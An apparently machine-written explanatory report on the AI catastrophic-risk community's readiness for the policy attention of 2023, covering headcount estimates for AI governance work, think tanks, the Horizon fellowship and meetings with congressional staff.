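# How prepared the AI catastrophic-risk community was for the policy attention of 2023

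## What happened in 2023, and what would readiness have required?

The AI catastrophic-risk community is the loose set of people and organisations working to prevent artificial intelligence from causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. Its first organisations date from the early 2000s, and for most of the time since, they worked in specialist circles with little public notice. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (a program that learns to produce text from enormous quantities of it). Within about a year the White House had issued an executive order on AI, the British government had held an international summit on its dangers, and EU negotiators had agreed the outline of an AI law. Officials suddenly wanted advice on advanced AI, which the community had been thinking about for two decades. Its ability to help them depended on the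 staff, think tanks, written proposals and government contacts it had when the requests began.

### From ChatGPT to the Bletchley summit

Newspapers reacted first. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) counted 748 news headlines on ChatGPT and AI in December 2022 and 2,716 in February 2023. The tone shifted too, though less. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of articles with at least some language evoking danger rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT's release to 44.8% after it. The researchers also noticed more mentions of unspecified "AI risks".

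The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. The letter also listed, in a single paragraph, what governments ought to put in place in the meantime: regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. The institute published a paper of policy recommendations on 12 April. Its page for the letter now shows 31,810 signatures.

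In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a history of the community, Campos and Schiff count the letter as one of three events that kept AI risk in the news that spring. Its signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Then Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing winner, resigned from Google, giving his growing worry about AI as the main reason. On 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified at a Senate hearing. DailyAI (2023) described May as a month of intensifying debate.

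The last of the three events was the release of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May. Its single sentence says that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no executive from Meta. According to the statement's preamble, people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short text would let them see how many experts shared that concern. In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs Top Academics*, the organisers also said they hoped to move extinction risk into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people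 can raise in politics without seeming absurd. The statement was brief enough for the chief executives of competing companies to sign, but it did not say what any government should do about the risk.

Governments acted over the following months. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), an annual collection of statistics on AI, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House on 21 July, President Biden issued his executive order on 30 October, and the AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November. EU negotiators reached a provisional deal on the AI Act on 9 December. The same report has the best data series on how much legislators' attention rose.

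| Measure | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AI in legislative proceedings, 80 countries | 1,247 | 2,175 |
| AI-related bills proposed in the US Congress | 88 | 181 |
| AI-related bills proposed in US state legislatures | 61 | 150 |
| AI-related bills passed into law, 128 countries | 39 | 28 |

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) counts bills differently but shows a similar acceleration. It found at least 75 in the two-year Congress that ended in January 2023 and at least 40 in the first few months of the next one.

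The number of AI bills becoming law (the bottom row of the table) fell, even as talk of AI in parliaments grew by about three-quarters. Congress passed just one of its 181 AI bills. The fall shows that attention can grow without an immediate increase in new laws, but it is poor evidence about what the attention eventually produced, because legislation is slow and many of the laws of 2023 were probably under way before ChatGPT.

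### Who belongs to the community

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the field's oldest organisation, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000 to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outdoes people at any cognitive task. According to Campos and Schiff, its staff had concluded by 2005 that such a system might wipe out humanity, and they turned to preventing that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to study threats to human survival, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wider public.

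Effective altruism and longtermism unite much of the community. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of helping others that do the most good; a group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Together, these ideas imply that extinction is an unusually bad outcome, because it removes every later generation as well as the present one, and that even a small cut in its probability looks worth a lot of money. Many members of the community reason this way. Others don't need to, because thinking that AI might kill everyone alive is reason enough to work on it, whatever they believe about the distant future.

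Most of the money came through Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), which is funded by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Technically, its staff recommend grants and the couple decide on them. It began an AI risk programme around 2015 or 2016 and had granted about $330 million to the field by 2023, on Campos and Schiff's figures. Its chief executive, Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, put its total giving at more than $750 million a year, across twelve areas that include malaria, farm animals and housing policy. Open Philanthropy was the obvious place for a think tank to seek funding to hire AI specialists in 2019 or 2021, so its pace of spending strongly affected how large the field had grown by 2023.

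The community overlaps with the AI industry. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano each led safety work at OpenAI; Amodei left to start Anthropic, a competitor, and Christiano to start a research non-profit. Open Philanthropy once gave OpenAI $30 million. Members of the community disagree about whether frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, reduce the danger or hasten it. These companies may employ many people who fear catastrophe, but they also have products to sell and an interest in how governments regulate them. It makes sense to count them separately, and to treat a chief executive's signature on the extinction statement as evidence of concern rather than of membership in the community.

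A different field, usually called AI ethics, works on harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions about hiring or credit, surveillance, opaque systems that nobody can hold to account, and the concentration of power in a few firms. It had early success with governments, more than is usual for a new technology. Campos and Schiff note that official AI strategies very commonly contained long sections on ethics. Officials who began to worry about AI in 2023 therefore already had advisers and a vocabulary, neither of which had much to do with extinction.

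The two groups have much in common, including support for independent audits and worries about privacy and manipulation. They disagree about severity and evidence. Critics of the catastrophic-risk community regard its central scenarios as speculative, and the community replies that waiting for evidence of an extinction is not an option. The campaigners of 2023 tried to address both groups' concerns. The first reference in the pause letter is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper by ethics researchers, and the second is *Superintelligence*. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that governments should address misinformation and malicious use as well as the threat to human existence.

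### Why proposals have to come first

The standard explanation of moments like 2023 comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a study of the US federal government. Kingdon argued that policymaking consists of three processes, which he called streams, that run side by side and mostly independently. He rejected the textbook account, in which officials notice a problem, experts draw up options, and then a minister or president picks one.

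The problem stream is the competition for officials' attention. Governments face thousands of problems and give serious attention to very few. A dramatic event can move a problem up the list, especially if it confirms something people already half believed, but it rarely determines how they understand the problem. People could take ChatGPT as a sign of lost jobs, cheating in schools, a race with China or a first step towards losing control of machines. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes research by Daniel Schiff which found that public discussion of AI on social media drew attention in Congress when it concerned the economy, but not when it concerned ethics.

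Solutions develop separately, in the policy stream. Researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest groups circulate, criticise and revise ideas, a process that Kingdon compared to evolution in a "policy primeval soup". According to *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016), an idea's survival depends on whether it would work if a government implemented it, whether it fits the values of the specialists who judge it, whether the budget can cover it, whether the public will tolerate it, and whether there is a reasonable chance that elected politicians will listen. Getting an idea into acceptable shape usually takes years, sometimes decades.

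The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration, pressure campaigns and swings in the national mood, which make leaders more or less willing to act. Kingdon said that a policy window opens when all three streams meet, and that it seldom stays open long. People he called policy entrepreneurs then try to attach a solution they already have to the current problem.

Proposals need to be prepared in advance because political attention can shift in a week, while an acceptable proposal takes years to develop. Anyone who starts writing once attention has shifted to a problem will generally finish after it has moved on. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2018) quotes Kingdon as saying that, once attention has shifted, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". A credible solution may also help keep politicians' attention on a problem,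 because they dislike dwelling on problems they cannot solve.

*Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who work within the multiple streams framework, reports the common complaint that scholars apply it loosely and define its terms inconsistently. The framework is more useful for deciding what to prepare than for predicting what will happen. A government in a hurry can avoid the wait for a policy to be developed by importing one that another country has already worked out, or by adopting something vague. Cairney's example of a vague policy is British "prevention" policy, where ministers embraced the idea of intervening early in people's lives without settling what anyone would do.

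Nicole Herweg and colleagues, whose work Signé summarises, later refined Kingdon's idea by distinguishing a window for getting a proposal onto the agenda from a later window for getting it adopted. Congress still had no comprehensive AI law by the end of 2025, while state legislatures passed 150 AI-related bills that year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). So Kingdon's "too late" applies fully to the executive order and the summit, which had fixed dates, but less to legislation, where a proposal that missed 2023 could get another hearing.

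### Four tests of readiness

In March 2024, Berger wrote on Open Philanthropy's behalf that the public's interest in AI had surprised the organisation, but that many of its grantees had worked on the issue for years and were "well-prepared" for the policy debate. That is a funder's description of its own grantees, and "well-prepared" could mean several things. Kingdon's account and the research that followed it suggest four meanings that can be checked separately. All four concern the capacity to influence policy, so a group could meet them all and still push for something harmful. It could also get its way without meeting any of them, because a president happened to be worried.

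One requirement for readiness was having enough people. Policymakers in Washington, London and Brussels were all working on AI policy in the same months of 2023, and in each city they needed advisers who understood both the technology and how government works. Nobody can train such advisers in a few weeks, so the relevant number is how many people already worked on AI governance, meaning the laws, norms and institutions that shape how AI is built and used. Counting the whole community would overstate its readiness, because before 2023 most of its effort went into technical research on making AI systems safe.

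Readiness depends on organisations as well as individual experts. Thomas Birkland found that the sudden, shocking events that are supposed to open policy windows often do not. According to Signé's account of his work, much depends on whether organised groups already exist and are ready to mobilise. A lone expert can advise officials by phone, but an established think tank can also hire, convene a meeting at short notice, answer a government consultation and lend its staff a name that officials recognise. Founding dates help show how prepared the community was, because an organisation set up in the summer of 2023 was a response to the window and cannot count as preparation for it.

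A proposal was ready if it was detailed enough to enact. An essay arguing that governments should monitor computing power would not meet that test, however persuasive it was. The pause letter called for tracking large pools of computing power, but before an official could turn that into a rule, somebody would have to settle how much computing power triggers the duty to report, who must report, to which agency and under what legal authority, what happens to a company that refuses, and what the scheme would cost to run. An idea that has been through Kingdon's soup has answers to most of these questions, and some record of how sceptics reacted to earlier versions.

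Finally, somebody in government has to be willing to listen. Officials under time pressure cannot evaluate every claim, so they rely on people they have reason to trust. Cairney therefore advises would-be policy entrepreneurs to build networks over the long term and learn the language of the places where decisions happen. The debate of 2023 did give outsiders an opening. In Sweden, *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) found preliminary signs that academics were steering the newspaper debate about AI while politicians stayed fairly quiet. But writing in newspapers is a weak substitute for knowing officials personally. Better evidence of readiness is whom officials already knew in November 2022: former colleagues, specialists on secondment in their offices, and researchers whose briefings they had read before they needed them.

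## How many people were working on AI governance for catastrophic-risk reasons?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, roughly 100 full-time equivalents (FTE) were working on AI governance because they feared a catastrophe. One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the same hours split among several people. The number comes from two estimates that members of the community published in September 2022 and January 2023. Both are rough, and they share some data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Even a generous definition of who counts gives only about 150 FTE.

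### Two estimates of about 100

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese (2022) listed organisations where people worked to reduce existential risk from advanced AI (the risk of extinction or something as permanent) and estimated how many researchers each employed. He used staff web pages where he could, and otherwise asked employees, checked publication records or used LinkedIn. He estimated that there were 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers, which he rounded to 300 and 100. The non-technical group covered research on governance and policy, plus studies of the field itself, such as his own.

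The non-technical list had twelve named organisations, with no more than ten people counted at any of them. McAleese added ten more people under "other", partly because about eight of the roughly 45 researchers he had found with the Google Scholar tag "AI governance" worked somewhere he hadn't listed. His low guesses for each organisation add up to 41 people and his high guesses to 203.

Hilton (2023) reached a similar number in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, written for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation with close ties to effective altruism. He estimated the whole field at about 400 FTE, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. Three-quarters did technical research, and the rest did strategy research, other governance research or advocacy.

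Hilton made three estimates and combined them. For one, he went through AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field, and judged how many people at each organisation worked directly on existential risk. He adapted the other two from existing estimates by McAleese and by Gavin Leech, who included academics outside the specialist organisations. The table gives Hilton's central figures, with 90% intervals in brackets.

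| Starting point | Technical safety (FTE) | Governance and strategy (FTE) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch database | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Leech's estimate, adapted | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese's estimate, adapted | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |
| Geometric mean of the three | 312 | 107 |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three figures, and one very high figure raises it less than it would raise an ordinary average. Using the geometric mean makes little difference to the governance estimate, because an ordinary average would be 111.

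On 19 December 2022, 80,000 Hours raised its estimate of the whole field from 300 people to 400. The share outside technical research fell from about a third to a quarter, so the estimate for governance stayed at about 100 while the estimate for technical research rose by about 100. Hilton said the new figure was meant to be a better estimate and did not reflect a notable change in the number of researchers.

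Applying the same one-quarter share to his interval of 200 to 1,000 gives 50 to 250 people in governance. This assumes the share holds at both ends of the interval, which nobody has checked, but the geometric mean of his three governance ranges gives a similar result of 45 to 265.

These estimates are not independent. McAleese's list is one of Hilton's three inputs, and the AI Watch database was used for another, as well as for 80,000 Hours' older figure of 300. The gap between 151 (from AI Watch alone) and 81 (from McAleese's list alone) is probably a better guide to the uncertainty than the agreement on 100. Hilton spent about two days on the estimate and thought that more work wouldn't change anyone's decisions. That was reasonable for him, because he wanted to know whether the field was neglected, and it was neglected at either 50 or 250 people, but a fivefold difference matters much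 more to a government looking for advisers.

### Who is in the hundred

Hilton counted only time spent on risks that might be existential. He left out people who were still training for the work, most research on AI ethics, and projects that might help indirectly, such as reducing conflict between great powers. These rules are sensible, but applying them means judging what each person works on and sometimes why, which is hard to do from a staff page.

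The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, was the hardest to estimate. McAleese found a core group of about five researchers there and another 20 to 30 people around them. They had produced over 20 publications so far that year, about half of them on AI governance. He estimated ten full-time equivalents (FTE). A commenter called Mauricio, citing someone knowledgeable, replied that well under ten of CSET's researchers focused on safety.

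A count based purely on motive is lower. Clarke (2022), in *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, guessed in January 2022 that around 60 people worked in AI governance out of concern for AI's very long-term effects. Another commenter added that very few people at CSET or the think tank The Future Society thought about AI in this way. The commenter said that people with this motive were more common at DeepMind and OpenAI, though still a minority, and made up most or all of the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy's AI team. Clarke's count leaves out people who worried about catastrophe but weren't longtermists. It also came a year before Hilton's estimate. If the group grew by 30% that year, it would have had nearly 80 members when governments began asking for help.

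Mauricio also disputed the counts for several organizations besides CSET. McAleese originally counted 93 non-technical researchers, and Mauricio argued for about 55. The Stanford and Berkeley existential risk initiatives, listed with a total of 15 people, had no full-time non-technical researchers. GoodAI, a company listed with ten, had a research plan that didn't mention policy. Two Cambridge University centres, listed with a total of 15, had at most a few people working on AI safety.

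McAleese accepted much of this and took about 40 people off the list. He also added 33, including ten more at OpenAI and DeepMind, eight at the research group Rethink Priorities and the ten under "other", which brought the total to 86. His totals of 93 and 86 were less than a week apart but covered quite different sets of people, so it is hard to trust the details of the list much, even if the errors happened to cancel out in the total.

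McAleese's final list of 86 people includes 20 at OpenAI and DeepMind, almost a quarter of the total. McAleese had low confidence in the number for each company, and thought each might have anywhere from one to 20. Without the staff at these companies, the count falls to 66. Mauricio's count of 55 still included ten of the two companies' staff, so the strictest count, which excludes them too, is about 45.

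Correcting other omissions would raise the number. McAleese listed no government bodies in 2022, so a civil servant who worried about extinction would not be counted. Nor would the technology specialists whom the Horizon Institute for Public Service places in US government offices and think tanks, unless they worked somewhere already on the list. There were probably few such people, but they may have mattered disproportionately because some already worked in the offices that would need advice.

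Hilton also estimated that about 800 people worked in complementary roles, meaning the support staff around the researchers. He calculated this from the ratio of researchers to total staff at organisations where AI Watch had enough data. The 90% interval ran from 2 to 2,357, so the figure is close to useless, and taking a quarter of it to estimate the support staff in governance would be no better. Support staff do matter for readiness, though, because a researcher who also has to organise events, manage the budget and answer the press will have less time for officials.

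### How many dealt with governments

Clarke divided governance work into stages. Strategy researchers look for broad goals that would make the arrival of advanced AI go better, and tactics researchers look for plans to achieve those goals. People in policy development turn a plan into a precise request that an official could act on. Advocates work out who should make the request, to whom and when, and civil servants or companies then implement it. According to Clarke, the later stages involve less solitary thinking and more meetings, for instance to learn who has authority over a policy and what they care about.

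Neither of the main estimates separates governance research from advocacy. Hilton counted the two together, and McAleese set out to count researchers. The nearest evidence is from three years later. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) listed 45 non-technical organisations with a total of 489 FTE and labelled each by its main activity. Those labelled "advocacy" had 79 FTE, or 16% of the total.

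The same share of the 2022 workforce would be 16 people. That may well be too many, because more than half of the 79 worked at organisations that started, or turned to advocacy, in 2023 or later. Of the twelve organisations named in 2022, only the Future of Life Institute has the label, and McAleese attributed four people to it. But 16 could also be too low, because a count of researchers would miss full-time advocates, and many researchers at think tanks brief officials as part of their job. A reasonable guess is that five to 20 people mainly dealt with governments, and that a larger group did so alongside research. Split evenly, the first group would be two to seven full-time people each for Washington, London and Brussels.

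The risk of being unready was familiar within the community. Ten months before ChatGPT, Clarke argued for doing some policy work even when it was unclear whether a particular idea was good, because the work built expertise, contacts and credibility. The alternative was to start learning how to make policy only at "crunch time", the years when the most important decisions about advanced AI are made.

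Nobody had worked out how many people would be enough. A reader asked Hilton, and McAleese eventually replied in October 2025 that a few thousand FTE seemed like the minimum, based on the resources similar problems had needed. His comparisons were large technical projects, such as the Human Genome Project and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, and he had used ChatGPT to find their staff numbers. Such projects may suggest how many scientists a technical problem requires, but they don't help much in estimating how many advisers a government needs. A congressional committee may need only two or three people it trusts, as long as they are available in the week it needs advice.

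### Growth since 2022

McAleese put the non-technical workforce at about 500 FTE in 2025, five times his rounded figure for 2022. The lists behind the two figures cover different sets of organisations, and separating them changes the estimate of growth. Without that separation, the figures imply that the workforce grew by 71% a year and was about to expand rapidly in 2022.

| Organisations on the 2025 list | Number | FTE in 2022 | FTE in 2025 |
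|---|---|---|---|
| Also named on the 2022 list | 12 | 76 | 166 |
| Founded by 2022 but not on the 2022 list | 13 | not counted | 128 |
| New since 2023, government bodies in the UK, EU and US | 3 | none | 85 |
| New since 2023, all others | 17 | none | 110 |

The twelve organisations on both lists grew by about 30% a year, but some of that growth comes from a change in how McAleese counted. In 2022 he found 21 research fellows at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, one of the two Cambridge centres, but counted only four FTE, noting that many also worked elsewhere. In 2025 he counted 25. His figure for CSET rose from ten to 20, although he had already found more than 20 people there in 2022. The other ten organisations grew from 62 to 121 FTE, or 25% a year. Most of that increase was at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew from ten to 40, and at the forecasting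 group Epoch AI, which grew from four to 20.

Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, gave the same growth rate, 25% a year, for research talent that had gone on to work in the field. Kidd helps run MATS, a training programme whose researchers are mostly technical, so the figure is only a loose check on growth in governance work. Still, it makes 71% look implausible as the pace of hiring at established organisations.

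Some of the 13 organisations missing from the 2022 list, such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, work on extreme risks and should arguably have been in the original count. Others, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, with 15 FTE each, are closer to the AI ethics field and were added because the definition got wider.

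A fairer growth rate would require a 2022 figure for those 13, and none exists. If they grew at the same 30% a year as the twelve, they had about 59 FTE in 2022, and the workforce that year under the wider definition would have been about 135 instead of 86. Growth from 135 to 489 is about 3.6-fold, or 54% a year (44% without the three government bodies). The field still grew quickly, but perhaps a third of the apparent fivefold increase comes from adding organisations that already existed.

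The 195 FTE at new organisations are a real increase, but they came too late to help with the first requests from governments. The EU set up the largest new employer, the European AI Office (50 FTE), in 2024. Its staff, like those of the British and American institutes, were hired because governments became interested in AI, and many may never have belonged to the catastrophic-risk community. The new organisations also include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the oldest in the field, which according to McAleese ended its technical research and started advocacy in 2024.

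McAleese's own growth rate for non-technical staff is about 30% a year, but he calculated it over 2010 to 2025 and assumed that every organisation had its 2025 headcount from the day it opened. This overstates headcount in the early years and understates growth. He also noted that the number of Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" had risen from 45 to more than 300. Anyone can choose that tag, whatever their reason for working on the subject, so the increase is better evidence of the label's popularity than of the community's size.

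There doesn't seem to be a comparable count for 2026. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, written for 80,000 Hours, called McAleese's 2025 total of 1,100 technical and non-technical staff a probable undercount, because it included only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. Qureshi's own estimate was "a few thousand people", but it covers a broader set of problems than Hilton's 400 did, including small groups using AI to seize power and the welfare of AI systems themselves. Qureshi did not separate governance from technical research. If governance still made up a quarter of the total, as Hilton estimated, a few thousand people would mean roughly 500 to 1,000 working on it. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated that the people working on safety at AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight,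 but that estimate does not cover people working on policy.

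## Which think tanks, fellows and Washington contacts were in place?

When ChatGPT came out, the catastrophic-risk community had one well-funded think tank in Washington, a few researchers at older institutions, a new fellowship programme and one organisation with lobbyists. None of its groups existed mainly to ask Congress for laws on advanced AI. Groups with that purpose began work between June 2023 and early 2024, after officials had started asking for help.

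### What existed before ChatGPT

The think tank in place was CSET, which opened at Georgetown University in 2019 under Jason Matheny. According to Bordelon's (2023) Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of CSET's money, including two grants worth $97 million. CSET worked on many questions about technology and security. Its spokesperson told Bordelon that it chose its own projects and that some of its researchers emphasised harms AI already causes.

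CSET also helped the community through its staff's later jobs, which put former colleagues in the executive branch before ChatGPT was released. Matheny went on to oversee technology and national security policy in the Biden White House, and later became chief executive of RAND, a much older research institution. Remco Zwetsloot, who helped launch CSET, co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

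RAND is harder to classify. It had advised governments for decades, so its contacts were in place early. But Open Philanthropy's $15.5 million in grants to RAND for work on AI and biosecurity arrived in April and May 2023. The research those grants paid for, and perhaps some of RAND's later work on the executive order, was therefore a response to the new attention.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that specialises in defence and foreign policy, received several grants from Open Philanthropy to study the dangers of advanced AI. One of them, in 2020, funded the work of Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing advanced AI. CNAS takes no institutional positions on policy, its spokesperson told Bordelon, so Scharre spoke for himself on licensing. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, also predates ChatGPT.

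The Future of Life Institute was the organisation with lobbyists. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute*, a summary of official disclosures, lists the bills they worked on. These were mostly spending bills and the innovation and competition package that Congress debated in 2021 and 2022, and they had little to do with preventing a catastrophe. One of the lobbyists, Tony Samp, was a good hire. He had been a senior adviser to Senator Martin Heinrich, and George Mason University's *Tony Samp*, a short biography, says he was also the founding director of the Senate's AI caucus and the main author of a $2.2 billion AI bill for Heinrich. In 2023 Heinrich became one of three senators whom the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, relied on for AI legislation.

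### The groups that appeared in 2023

Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that by October 2023 several well-funded AI policy groups, most of them linked to effective altruism, had appeared in Washington within a few months.

The Center for AI Policy was the first, in June. Its executive director, Green-Lowe, wrote in a 2025 appeal for donations that the center began with four volunteers with no political experience. It made its first professional hires that winter, and much of the original team left shortly afterwards. For most of its first year it had five or fewer full-time employees.

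Daniel Colson, an entrepreneur, launched the AI Policy Institute in August with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. It published research and opinion polls that news outlets covered widely, and by October it had met two dozen lawmakers. Colson had once helped run a project to start effective altruism groups at universities, but Matsakis found that he was keeping his distance from the movement. One of the movement's biggest donors, the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried, had been arrested for fraud in December 2022.

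The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy began publishing in late September. Its money came from Rethink Priorities, which had already received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy the year before to study AI governance. Eric Gastfriend, who ran a telehealth company, was meanwhile setting up Americans for Responsible Innovation with his own money.

| Organisation | Active on AI by | People | First federal lobbying registration |
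|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 2019 | 10 FTE in 2022 | – |
| CNAS | 2020 | – | – |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 2022 | 10 FTE in 2022 | – |
| Future of Life Institute | 2022 | 4 FTE in 2022 | Before ChatGPT, using outside lobbyists |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | – | September 2023 |
| Center for AI Policy | June 2023 | 4 volunteers at launch | Late 2023 |
| AI Policy Institute | August 2023 | – | – |
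| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | September 2023 | 8 FTE at Rethink Priorities in 2022 | – |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | October 2023 | – | March 2024 |

The FTE figures are McAleese's and cover only work on catastrophic risk. The lobbying dates are a better guide to when each group started regularly asking for particular laws than to when it first made contact, because the Center for AI Safety and the AI Policy Institute both met people in Congress before they had registered lobbyists.

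In a later article, *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, Bordelon reported that the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2023. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, or about $17 million a quarter, according to Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. The companies' figure covers all their federal lobbying, not just lobbying on AI.

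Americans for Responsible Innovation built the most experienced lobbying team of the new groups. It reported to the U.S. Senate (2024) that it spent $230,000 in the third quarter of 2024. One of its two lobbyists had been chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, and the other had been chief economist of the Senate's homeland security committee. People with that experience already know which offices matter on a given bill. But the group registered more than 15 months after ChatGPT's release and four months after the Bletchley summit.

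### How a Horizon fellowship works

In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot traced the idea for the Horizon fellowship to his time recruiting for CSET in 2019. He kept meeting people who understood the technology but had never worked in policy, which made them risky to hire. It was often easier to hire someone from the policy world and teach them the basics of AI, which left the technical people without a way into policy work.

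Open Philanthropy agreed to try a fellowship and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class. Fellows first do about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, on who the players in Washington are and how to write for policymakers. Then they and the possible host offices interview each other. If both sides agree, the fellow works at the office full time for one or two years. Horizon paid most fellows $105,000 a year plus a health insurance stipend, and paid junior fellows, mostly recent graduates, $70,000. Zwetsloot wanted the pay high enough not to put people off, but low enough to attract those who would later accept a government salary.

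According to Bordelon, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay the salaries of fellows who work in Congress or federal agencies. The host gets a full-time specialist without using its own salary budget. The host also decides what the fellow works on, so Horizon pays staff it does not manage.

By October 2023 more than a dozen fellows were at work. Of the three senators working with Schumer on AI, Heinrich and Mike Rounds each had an AI fellow, and Todd Young had a fellow working on biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing for advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows had also gone to the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, RAND, and CSET. Photographs show Heinrich's and Rounds's fellows at a closed Senate meeting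 on AI in September.

Some of these people may have arrived with a second class in 2023, so the list may overstate what was in place when ChatGPT came out. Still, Open Philanthropy had published a description of the programme by August 2022, and the first class is probably the clearest case of the community preparing for policy attention before it came. The list includes only six congressional offices, but among them were the offices of most of the senators leading on AI and two of the committees likely to handle an AI bill.

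Some placements outlasted the fellowship. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its fellow permanently. A later Founders Pledge evaluation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, recommends the institute to donors and says that it had placed more than 50 fellows and that everyone who finished had stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge thought it was too early to be confident about the effect on careers, which seems right, because people who apply for the fellowship already want to work in government.

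### What congressional staff knew and wanted

Most congressional offices had no Horizon fellow. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a published conversation between Akash Wasil and hath, is the most detailed account of what congressional staff knew about AI in 2023. That spring, Wasil was working at the Center for AI Safety on a response to a federal agency's request for comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. He wanted to know how policymakers would react to ideas such as licensing, so he went to Washington and had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June.

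He had almost no policy experience and got most of his meetings by sending a short mass email to staff who covered technology. He doubted he could have gotten as many meetings on any other subject. Most of the people he met were legislative assistants or legislative correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director.

The congressional staff Wasil met knew very little about AI and were keen to learn. Some asked what a large language model was, or how many companies were building the most advanced systems. Others asked about deepfakes, or how to regulate without stifling innovation or losing to China. Wasil had expected them to laugh at the idea of extinction, but few had firm opinions and some were already worried. Even so, most were glad somebody else was working on it and had no plans to do so themselves. In about 10% of offices, staff said their member was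 very interested and thinking of introducing a bill or joining someone else's.

Many also asked whether he had draft legislation, and he did not. He had written a response of more than 20 pages to the agency, and halfway through the trip he started handing out a one-page summary. Kingdon's advice to have a solution ready was very practical here, because a busy staffer could have passed a short draft bill to a colleague but could do much less with a general case for licensing.

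Wasil pointed out that congressional staff are polite to everyone, so friendly meetings are weak evidence of influence. He gave more weight to what some of them did next, such as sending him drafts or introducing him to colleagues and, in two cases, to members of Congress. He found about four people (three Democrats and one Republican) who cared a lot about extinction risk and could help move legislation, and he thought finding them was probably most of what the trip achieved. He had also played down humans losing control of AI by putting it in a longer list of dangers, so the warm reception is weaker evidence of how staff would have taken the community's central argument.

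Before leaving, Wasil had consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance, between a tenth and a fifth of the field. The vast majority had never spoken to congressional staff. Several encouraged him, most found the question confusing, and one prominent person told him not to go. They worried that a clumsy advocate could do harm. Wasil also recalled that, before GPT-4, many people in the field thought they would look crazy if they raised extinction with policymakers. His impression was that those who did talk to government had concentrated on the executive branch, which can act faster than Congress. This fits with the fact that the community's best contacts had worked in the White House.

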